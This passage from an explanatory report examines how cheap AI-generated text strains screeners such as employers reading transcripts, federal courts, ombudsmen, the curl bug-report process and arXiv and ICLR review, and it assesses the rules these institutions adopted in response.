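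None of the three studies observed employers. Hausman and colleagues argue that grades that are closer together give employers less information, and they plan to test the consequences with tax records. Stephanie Burt, a professor of English at Harvard, told Harvard Magazine that inflation had made the university's grades "almost unintelligible to many employers and graduate schools," but this is one professor's impression. Economists could measure employers' declining interest in cover letters on Freelancer.com because the site records every callback, but employers leave no such record when they skim a transcript.

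In theory, employers can adjust to some kinds of inflation easily. If every student's average rises by 0.2, an employer who used to require 3.5 can require 3.7 and interview the same people. But employers lose information when inflation changes students' ranking or crowds them together at the top of the scale. According to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* (2026), published by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the median grade point average at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years. Half of each class now graduates with an average between 3.83 and 4.

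A grade average is still harder to devalue than a cover letter, because it combines dozens of courses and many of them include supervised exams. In the Midwest, the largest effect consistent with the data would add about 0.06 to the grades in a course with an average amount of unsupervised work, which an employer would hardly notice. The risk may be greater in fields where students write nearly everything at home, and employers who care about writing are likely to hire from those fields.

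### What easy grades cost students

Inflated grades can also harm the students who receive them by weakening their incentive to study. The evidence comes from high schools. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Los Angeles and Maryland to measure each teacher's leniency by how far their grades exceeded what students' test scores and other characteristics would predict.

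Students whose math and English teachers were one standard deviation more lenient scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. They were also less likely to finish high school or enroll in college, and in Maryland, where the data include earnings, they earned less in the first years after school. The paper's headline cost of $213,872 is the total loss in lifetime earnings for all the students one such teacher has in a year. Fortune (2026) put the loss for an individual student at about $150 a year when a grade rises from a B to a B-plus.

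Leniency toward students at risk of failing had different effects. Teachers who were more willing to give passing grades reduced the number of students who had to repeat a year and raised graduation rates. The fall in failures at the Israeli university may therefore have helped some students, even if it made a passing grade less informative.

The high school results may not carry over to AI, because a lenient teacher lowers the standard while a chatbot makes the same standard easier to meet. But both reduce the work a student must do to get an A. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found signs of this in data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their time on homework fell by 30 percent, but within six months their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 percent. The estimates compare students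 who adopted AI at different times, so something else that changed when a student took up AI could explain part of the fall in exam scores.

Students face a social dilemma. Denning and colleagues cite a study in which students who happened to receive higher grades did better in the long run. A student therefore has good reason to want a higher grade, even if all students learn less when high grades are easy to get.

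### Harvard limits the number of A's

An instructor who grades strictly while colleagues do not may lose students and get worse evaluations, without making the university's A's any more meaningful. Stuart Shieber, the computer scientist who led Harvard's subcommittee on grading, told Harvard FAS that grade inflation had been "a collective-action problem" for decades, because all the instructors could see it but none could solve it alone.

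In May 2026 the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's from fall 2027. An instructor may give A's to 20 percent of the students in a course, plus four more, and as many A-minuses as they like. The extra four matter most in small classes. A seminar of 10 students can have six A's, while a lecture course of 150 can have 34. Shieber's subcommittee expected A's to fall to about 35 percent of grades. About 60 percent of courses already met the limit.

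In a separate vote, 498 to 157, the faculty replaced grade averages with students' average percentile rank for deciding honors and prizes. That ranking will not appear on transcripts, so employers will not see it. Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty voted 364 to 292 against letting these courses also award a "satisfactory-plus."

In Harvard FAS's *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026), Alisha Holland, a professor of government on the subcommittee, argued for a rule, saying that informal requests to grade more strictly have had small, temporary and uneven effects. She added that junior faculty, women and minorities know best the disadvantages of grading more strictly when others don't, and that a cap "binds us all equally."

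In a February survey by the Harvard Undergraduate Association, 85 percent of respondents rejected the cap. Student and faculty critics called it harsh and said it intruded on academic freedom. Richard Thomas, a classicist who opposed it, told Harvard Magazine that a fixed outcome in classes of 20 or fewer would probably "breed cut-throat competition" where students ought to learn together. Burt, who supported the cap, agreed that it would discourage collaboration in some courses but thought its benefits outweighed this. The faculty will review the policy after three years.

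The cap addresses leniency better than it addresses AI. If an instructor knows which students did the best work but gives nearly everyone an A, a cap makes the instructor use that knowledge. It doesn't help if the instructor can't tell whose work it is. In the invented course of 100 students, 65 hand in A-quality essays and the cap allows 24 A's. If the essays look equally good and the instructor chooses among them at random, only about 11 of the 30 strong students get an A. The average A student is still worth 78 to an employer, and most of the strong students now have an A-minus.

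Real essays are not identical, so an instructor would do better than chance. But if A's are capped, an A for a student who used a chatbot may take one away from a student who did not.

### Supervised exams return to Princeton

Supervision gives an instructor some assurance about who did the work. Princeton had not supervised exams since 1893, when it introduced an Honor Code under which each student signed a pledge not to cheat and promised to report anyone who did. On May 11, 2026, the faculty voted to resume supervision, with one vote against, as Bonette (2026) reported in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*. The new rule took effect on July 1.

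The deans' memos to the faculty, Jarrett and Gordin's *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (2026), explain why the old system stopped working. AI on a small device makes cheating easier and much harder for other students to see. Students had also become reluctant to report cheating openly for fear that classmates would shame them on social media, and many reports were now anonymous and difficult to follow up. Reporting had become another social dilemma, because the student who reports bears the whole burden while every honest student in the room benefits.

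Instructors had also moved many take-home exams into the classroom after ChatGPT appeared, so the lack of supervision there mattered more. Under the new rule, instructors stay in the room as witnesses but do not interfere, and the student-run Honor Committee still decides cases.

Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor of sociology and international affairs, said that much of the demand for supervision came from students, and called AI "the breaking point," according to AACRAO, an association of university registrars. But in a survey of 806 students that Bonette cites, 50.1 percent favored supervision and 44.9 percent opposed it. Opponents argued that the university should trust students to behave honorably. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) gives the first figures published since the change, but they cover the years before it,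 so they cannot show whether supervision works.

Supervised exams do not suit everything a university teaches. Chirikov notes that nobody can produce a well-researched essay or a software project in a timed exam, and that universities that rely only on such exams may measure a narrower set of skills than they mean to teach. He suggests asking students to document how they worked or to explain their choices in a follow-up conversation. Both take more of the instructor's time than marking an essay.

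Instructors have been slow to change. At the Israeli university, 40 percent of instructors told Hausman and colleagues that they had not changed their courses in response to students' use of AI. In the Midwestern data, half or less of a typical student's grade came from unsupervised work before the pandemic. That share was near 100 percent in fall 2020, was about 60 percent when ChatGPT appeared, and stayed between 50 and 63 percent afterwards.

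## Complaints, lawsuits and bug reports that someone must answer

Some institutions must deal with every request they receive, whereas an employer can skip a cover letter. A court has to rule on each lawsuit, and an ombudsman, an official who settles complaints against companies or public bodies, has to consider each complaint. AI has made such requests easy to write, but a person must still read them and check whether the claims are true. Everyone who files a request shares these readers' time, so when one person uses more of it, others wait longer or get less.

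Software security offers an extreme example. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the free data-transfer program curl, quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security in his slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI tool scanned a large business application for $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone fixed anything.

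### Why a small rise can mean a long wait

Suppose an office can handle 100 requests a day. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, some take longer than others, and one clerk handles them in order. The average time a request spends in the office, counting both waiting and handling, is

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 80 requests a day, the wait is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. At 95 requests, it is 1/5 of a day, or 96 minutes, so an increase of less than a fifth in requests makes the wait four times as long. An office with time to spare can catch up after a busy morning, while one near its limit carries the backlog for days. At 100 requests or more, the backlog keeps growing indefinitely.

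Longer requests have the same effect as more requests. If the office still receives 80 a day but each takes about 18 percent longer to check, its capacity falls to 85 a day and the average time again rises to 96 minutes.

The formula also shows the externality of an extra request. If the office that already receives 95 requests a day receives one more, the average time rises to two hours. The newcomer waits two hours, and the other 95 people each wait 24 minutes longer, a total of 38 hours. People deciding whether to send a complaint have no reason to count those 38 hours.

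Real offices have several staff and handle urgent matters first. They may also spend less time on each request as the backlog grows. The harm is then hastier decisions, and the wait may not change.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

The best measurements come from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, at least one side had no lawyer (was "pro se") in about 11 percent of cases. That share reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490, and another 29,323 were filed in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The increase came from plaintiffs, while the number of defendants without a lawyer fell slightly.

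Court records do not show who used a chatbot, so Shah and Levy looked for indirect signs. The rise was steep in types of cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely visible in types that require sustained expertise, such as patent suits. All but six states had more of these cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote and underrepresents people without lawyers, so it does not show how many of those people use AI.

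In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined 12,842 complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers in two categories of cases. He scored each one for features typical of AI writing, using complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold. After allowing for false alarms, he estimated that 13.9 percent of the later complaints were AI-written, excluding those on standard court forms. Across all civil cases, plaintiffs without lawyers filed 4,152 suits per quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35 percent of the later suits were additional. Comparing the two percentages does not settle how much of the rise is due to AI, because they cover different sets of cases and someone can take a chatbot's advice but still write the complaint in their own words.

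Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and a change in legal aid or public attitudes could also lead more people to sue. Self-representation grew much faster than representation by lawyers on either baseline, but the size of the increase depends on the starting year. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that, on one baseline, cases without a lawyer had risen by 86 percent by fiscal year 2025, while cases with lawyers rose by 21 percent, a sign that litigation in general was growing. Measured from 2019, cases without a lawyer rose by 62 percent and cases with lawyers fell by 3 percent.

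The same paper gives a reason to think that people are using AI where legal help is expensive or hard to find. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose little in areas where help is cheap or easy to find, and it fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent in appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims.

### What the extra lawsuits cost and gain

Each lawsuit adds entries to the court's record, such as motions, responses and orders. Shah and Levy counted the entries from the first 180 days of cases without a lawyer. By the second quarter of 2025, the average court had 158 percent more of these entries than before AI, because there were more cases and the average case had 23.3 entries instead of 16.9. The average case with lawyers also had more entries, up from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

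Yet the heavier load has not measurably delayed other litigants so far. Total civil filings in 2025 were about 14 percent above their earlier average, but the share of cases that ended within 180 days stayed in its usual range. The queueing formula predicts a marked slowdown for a court near its limit, so either the courts had capacity to spare or judges and clerks spent less time on each filing. The records don't show which. A 180-day window also misses delays in longer cases.

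Some of the new work is catching errors. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* describes more than a dozen suits against employers in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs for briefs with fake or misstated precedents. Defendants usually have to pay a lawyer to answer even a hopeless claim. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49 percent more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025.

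If the effort of writing a complaint had screened out weak claims, as the effort of writing a proposal screened out weaker applicants on Freelancer.com, the suits added once AI removed that effort should be weaker than the old ones. Shah and Levy found little sign of this. Among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63 percent after ChatGPT's release, compared with 60 percent before, and 23 percent ended in a settlement, compared with 20 percent. The old barrier may therefore have kept out good claims about as often as bad ones.

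Cohen-Sasson's results are less favorable. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints he flagged as AI-written and 53.6 percent of the others. A larger share of the flagged complaints came from people suing for the first time, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study found that plaintiffs without lawyers had begun to win more often. Such plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

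The clearest measured benefit is that settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, since a plaintiff who settles usually gets something. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) also reports that Amr Abouelmagd, who had no lawyer, won a ruling from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in an international custody dispute after using ChatGPT to help write his motions. It is harder to say how many of the new plaintiffs could not have afforded a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson notes that the surge does not neatly match the poorer groups that debates about access to justice usually focus on.

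### Complaints to British public bodies

In Britain the increases are also large, but the evidence that AI caused them is weaker. Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and social landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. A 2023 law tightened the regulation of social landlords, so tenants may have had other reasons to complain.

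Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible surges of this kind in 11 jurisdictions. They think AI is probably behind many of them, mostly because it generates text easily. But they plot volumes for 12 services, and only some of these began to rise around the release of ChatGPT. For all 12, the link to AI is based on statements by officials or other reputable sources. Some German social courts, for example, attribute much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

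Staff in Britain give similar accounts. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a digest of a Guardian report, cites a caseworker for a Labour member of Parliament who estimated that AI had written about half of the emails her office receives. It also cites local government lawyers who said that complaints that once filled two pages are often ten times longer. Lewis (2026) reported in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* that Rhondda Cynon Taf, a council in south Wales, noted an increase in complaints probably written with AI in its annual report on social services. These are impressions, and people who write well can also produce long, fluent emails. But if the complaints really are ten times longer, staff's workload could rise sharply even where the number of complaints does not.

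In his article *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (2026), Mark Buck, who runs a group of financial advice firms, accepts that AI helps customers explain legitimate concerns but argues that it also produces long complaints with little evidence behind them. He has an interest in the matter because firms like his have to answer such complaints.

### From worthless bug reports to too many good ones

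The curl project's experience suggests that better AI would not solve the problem, even if fewer requests were worthless. Curl's software is in phones, cars and televisions, and Stenberg estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws. During 2025 it received many AI-written reports describing nonexistent functions and crashes that had never happened.

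Stenberg first asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the software news site LWN. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the worthless reports had stopped by April. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI. The end of payments may have driven away some careless reporters. Developers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, though, so better tools were probably the main reason.

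The better reports took more work. Stenberg can reject a report once he has shown it to be false, but if it is true he must assess the flaw, write a fix, work out when the bug appeared and publish a warning. In May, Stenberg wrote on his blog that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his working days on them. For a time in October, about ten arrived each day, according to his weekly email of October 24.

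These reports also do good, since each repaired flaw makes the software safer, but the gain may be small. As of May, the curl project had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. Many of the new reports concern combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

In November, at the curl project's request, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something real, but nearly all of it was minor. A batch from one sender is not a diffuse harm in itself, but many separate people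 now run similar tools and often report the same flaw.

AI has also brought curl more help. More than 200 people contributed code in 2026, a record, and many of them used AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 21. Volunteers now pick up reported bugs and propose fixes, but Stenberg still has to review their work, and in October the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. The pressure eased in late November, when the project received only eight reports in a week, none of them a real vulnerability. In his latest email, on December 5, Stenberg mentioned 25 more findings from Anthropic's service that the team had put off until after its next release.

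### Who may close the door

In July 2026 the curl project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called it the *curl summer of bliss* (2026) and advised anyone with an emergency to buy a contract. Shah and Levy give the earlier example of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023 after receiving about five times its usual number. Private organizations can refuse reports and submissions because nobody has a right to their attention.

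Even curl has limited freedom to dismiss reports. The project considered dismissing all minor vulnerabilities, but if it refuses to register a real one in the international catalog of software flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it. Since October 26, it has instead asked people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly so that outsiders can share the work.

Federal courts have much less room to limit filings. People have had a legal right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, and judges cannot turn cases away wholesale. Judges must also read filings from people without lawyers charitably and overlook technical defects, which takes more of their time, and only Congress can add judges. An ombudsman is in a similar position, because the people who turn to one have usually already complained to the organization involved. If the ombudsman closed for a month,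 many of them could only go to court.

Limiting how many requests each person can send would not help much either, because most people with a grievance have only one. A fee would quickly reduce the number of requests, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that such barriers often make access less equal. Some public bodies have tried milder measures. Ireland's data protection regulator, for example, has asked people to "submit something short and to the point," as Brennan (2026) reported in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission*.

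Courts could instead increase their capacity. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or letting judges use AI, which current guidance forbids for drafting opinions. Either would let courts handle more cases without turning anyone away, but each litigant would get less of a federal judge's own attention.

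## Scientific papers and peer review

Scientists, like the curl project, depend on a few people to read what many others send. In many fields, a researcher posts a paper as a preprint, which anyone can read before experts have assessed it, then submits it to a journal or conference for peer review by other specialists, who are usually unpaid. AI speeds up the writing and some of the research, so reviewers have more to check.

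arXiv, the largest preprint archive, covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It received 17,271 papers in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). About 300 volunteer moderators check that papers meet a minimum standard. Split equally, that September's papers would have come to about 135 per moderator, although staff and software do some of the checking. Submissions were already growing before ChatGPT, but the growth has sped up. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), written on arXiv's behalf, reports that submissions doubled in the eight years to September 2024 and doubled again in the next two.

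### More papers from each author

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, and SSRN, which covers social science and law. Paul Ginsparg, one of the researchers, founded arXiv.

Authors rarely say whether they used AI, so the team inferred it from the abstracts. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the two sets to find which words the model uses more often than people do. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its mix of words was close enough to the model's, and they treated an author as an adopter from the month of their first such paper.

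The team then compared adopters' output before and after adoption with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. Adoption was associated with 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN.

These figures may overstate AI's effect. An author can be counted as an adopter only by posting a paper, so the date of adoption is likely to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The increase would still be a gain for science if the extra papers were as good as the earlier ones.

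### When complex prose marks a weaker paper

To compare the preprints' quality, the team measured the complexity of the writing with a standard readability score, which rates longer sentences and longer words as harder to read. They judged quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average. This reversal appeared in all three archives, and also when the team measured promotional language instead of complexity.

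Because preprints from spring 2024 had only a few months to reach a journal, the team also used data from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. Its 2024 meeting had 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions. Reviewers' scores showed the same reversal, although reviewers who suspected AI use may have marked papers down for that reason alone.

In the cover-letter model, a signal that everyone can send with little effort is uninformative. Complex prose in AI-assisted papers is still informative, but it now suggests a weaker paper, where it used to suggest a stronger one. One possible explanation is that authors who had the model write most of the text got the most complex prose and had the least to say. Reviewers who knew which papers were AI-assisted could take this into account. Without that knowledge, they can't easily tell whether complex prose in a given paper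 is a good sign or a bad one.

Reviewers may then rely more on an author's reputation or university, as employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on reviews of freelancers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that this would undo some of AI's benefit to less established scientists.

### The limits of detecting AI from text

Detecting AI use from a paper's text does not show whether a scientist asked a chatbot to correct the grammar or to write the whole paper, and it misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. Kusumegi and colleagues looked only at abstracts, could not tell which author of a joint paper had used AI, and trained their detector on the vocabulary of one early model.

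Such methods work better for estimating how common AI use is than for judging one paper. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for style words that suddenly became more common. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of abstracts in 2024, and on up to 40 percent in some groups of papers. These are lower bounds because many authors use AI without leaving such words in the text.

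### Help with English and with finding sources

Output rose most among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. Kusumegi and colleagues used a rough method, guessing authors' native language from their names and institutions. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, AI adoption was associated with 43 percent more papers on arXiv and 89 percent more on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 24 percent on arXiv to 46 percent on SSRN. Some good research that used to wait for someone to polish the English probably now appears sooner.

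AI also seems to widen what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues used 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who came from Bing with readers who came from Google, before and after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Readers from Bing opened books 26 percent more often than expected from the comparison, and chose slightly newer documents with fewer citations. In their own papers, adopters were 12 percent more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four months newer. Kusumegi and colleagues found no sign that AI was steering everyone toward the same famous papers.

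### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. An author who asks one for sources and doesn't check them may cite a paper that doesn't exist.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched for fabricated references in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and reported the results in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Of the 97.1 million references they checked, 4,046 matched no existing publication. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in 2026 through mid-February. Topaz's group named other possible causes besides AI, including more activity by paper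 mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

The count by Topaz's group is probably far too low. It left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), and an invented paper is unlikely to have one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of Kusumegi's co-authors, reports a much higher figure using a different method. Some references have always failed to match any database, because of typing errors or obscure sources, and that share was stable until late 2022. The team attributed any rise above it to AI. They estimated about 8,140 nonexistent references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's group found in more than three years.

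Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 fake references in 2025 across PubMed Central and three preprint archives, assuming that the trend up to August continued. The method cannot identify which individual references are fake. Any other change since 2022 that made real references harder to match would inflate the estimate.

Most of these references seem to be spread across many papers rather than concentrated in the work of a few dishonest authors. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the harm therefore comes from papers that look normal and contain one or two invented sources. Moderators and reviewers usually miss these sources. An estimated 79 percent of nonexistent references in papers sent to arXiv got past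 its moderation, and 85 percent of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still there when a journal published the paper.

One invented reference in a long list may do little damage, but researchers share the scientific literature and build on it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent papers listed in Google Scholar because real papers cite them. An author who looks up an invented reference there may find it listed and conclude that the paper exists.

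The same study found that invented references more often credited researchers who were already prominent, and that even the genuine references in the affected papers favored prominent authors. Kusumegi and colleagues had found the reverse among AI adopters in general. Both results could hold if authors who don't check their references also accept whatever the model suggests, while more careful authors use AI to search more widely.

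### Four new rules in a year

Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv tightened its rules four times. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first change, which took effect on October 31, 2025. arXiv's computer science section would consider review articles, which summarize existing research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only if they had already passed peer review elsewhere. Neither needs new results, so a chatbot can write one easily. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that arXiv described many of them as little more than annotated bibliographies.

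On January 21, 2026, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the purpose was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending rubbish.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires indisputable evidence, such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. All co-authors who agreed to the paper are normally responsible. After the year, arXiv may require an author's next papers, typically three, to pass peer review before it accepts them, according to CERN Courier (2026).

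Unlike the others, this rule targets the careless act. It gives each author a reason to check references, which is a small effort compared with the penalty. But a critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv could apply it to so many papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 3,350 nonexistent references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. If each affected paper had two, the rule would have applied to nearly 1,700 papers that month, most of them otherwise normal, and full enforcement would have meant suspending thousands of authors.

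On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at any time. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. September's submissions had led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers, so other people's papers could wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

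That month arXiv received 42,152 submissions, a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### What a limit per person can do

With a cap of two papers per person, 42,152 submissions must have come from at least 21,076 people. The total also depends on how many people submit, which the cap does not affect.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 19,000 people submit one paper each in a month and another 1,000 submit five each, for a total of 24,000 papers. A cap of two papers per person cuts the total to 21,000. If the number of submitters then grows by 3 percent a month, the total is back above 24,000 within five months. So a cap can give arXiv some time, which is what it says it wants, but cannot hold the total down for long.

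A limit of 24 also does not affect the growth that Kusumegi and colleagues measured. An author who goes from two preprints a year to three is still far below it. If thousands of authors do the same, the moderators' work grows by half without anyone breaking a rule or sending an unreasonable number of papers.

The October record doesn't prove that the cap failed. Submissions rose 4 percent from September, compared with an average of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years, but a single month can differ from the trend for many reasons, and the rise might have been larger without the cap. The total also doesn't measure quality. If the cap stopped some of the worst mass submitters, moderators may have had less work even with more papers, and when a team is near its limit, a small reduction in work can shorten the wait considerably.

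### Limits tied to reviewers

ICLR introduced two limits for its 2027 conference. Each person may be an author of at most 20 submissions, and of only one submission that has no author qualified to review other papers in return. The second limit mainly applies to newcomers who have never published at a major AI conference. They can still appear on several papers if each has a qualified co-author.

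ICLR's organizers explained that the field was growing faster than its supply of experts, and that much of this growth came before AI could do a substantial part of the research. But AI now lets people who don't understand a field produce something that looks like a paper in it. Each ICLR submission received about four reviews in 2024, so a team that submits three papers and cannot review other papers needs about twelve reviews and contributes none.

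About 20 percent of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The organizers rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of the program committee. They also said many of the papers were excellent.

Neither limit would have reduced 2026 submissions by much. About 40 percent of the papers without a reviewer, or 8 percent of all submissions, came from authors who submitted several such papers. The newcomer limit would still have let these authors submit one each, so it would have cut submissions by less than 8 percent. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers. The organizers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20, but they set the limit that high partly because junior researchers can't always control which papers a senior colleague joins. They expect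 many more papers without a reviewer in 2027, which would give the newcomer limit more effect.

SocArXiv, a preprint archive for the social sciences, stopped accepting most new papers about AI in November 2025. Cohen (2026), the archive's director, wrote that the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve moderators, encourage people to submit such papers elsewhere, and allow time to write a formal AI policy. The pause was simple to apply because moderators can tell what a paper is about more easily than whether AI wrote it. But it also kept out careful work on AI and could still let in AI-written papers on other subjects.

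| Rule | What it limits | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv cap | Submissions by one person, two a month | A co-author submits the paper |
| ICLR overall limit | Papers on which one person is an author, 20 | Leave that person off the author list |
| ICLR newcomer limit | Papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors, one per author | Add a qualified reviewer who did no work on the paper |
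| SocArXiv pause | Papers about AI, for about three months | Post the paper on another archive |

ICLR's organizers admit that their rule gives experienced researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships," in which they put their name on work they didn't do. They have asked people to report such offers.

Reviewers, like authors, are tempted to use AI. Someone with four papers to review by Friday can ask a chatbot for a draft. *AI-assisted peer review* cites an estimate that AI may have written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at four machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher when reviewers reported lower confidence. If authors and reviewers both leave the thinking to AI, a paper can pass peer review without any person examining it closely.

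### Who pays for the limits

Newcomers bear much of the burden. An honest student without contacts in a field may find it hard to get an endorsement from an established author, and a newcomer with two good papers must choose one for ICLR. There is some reason to look more closely at newcomers, since Zhao and colleagues found that 32 percent of arXiv authors whose papers contained unmatched references had no earlier publications. But most newcomers have done nothing wrong, and many of the people who gain most from AI's help with English are also new to publishing in English.

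Prolific researchers have a different complaint. Avasthi (2026) gives the example of a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work and can't post them all in one month. Rejected papers also count toward arXiv's limit, so an author may hold back an unusual paper rather than risk losing one of two monthly submissions. A paper mill can get around the limit by rotating the people who submit. Large collaborations can do the same, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected. The limit is therefore hardest on people who work alone or in small groups.

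arXiv could instead charge a fee for each paper. Authors would pay for the moderators' time, and dividing submissions among co-authors would not reduce the total. The lab with three papers could post all three. But a fee that is small for a well-funded lab would be an obstacle for a student in a poor country, and arXiv is free so that such people can use it. A paper mill could add the fee to the price it charges its customers.

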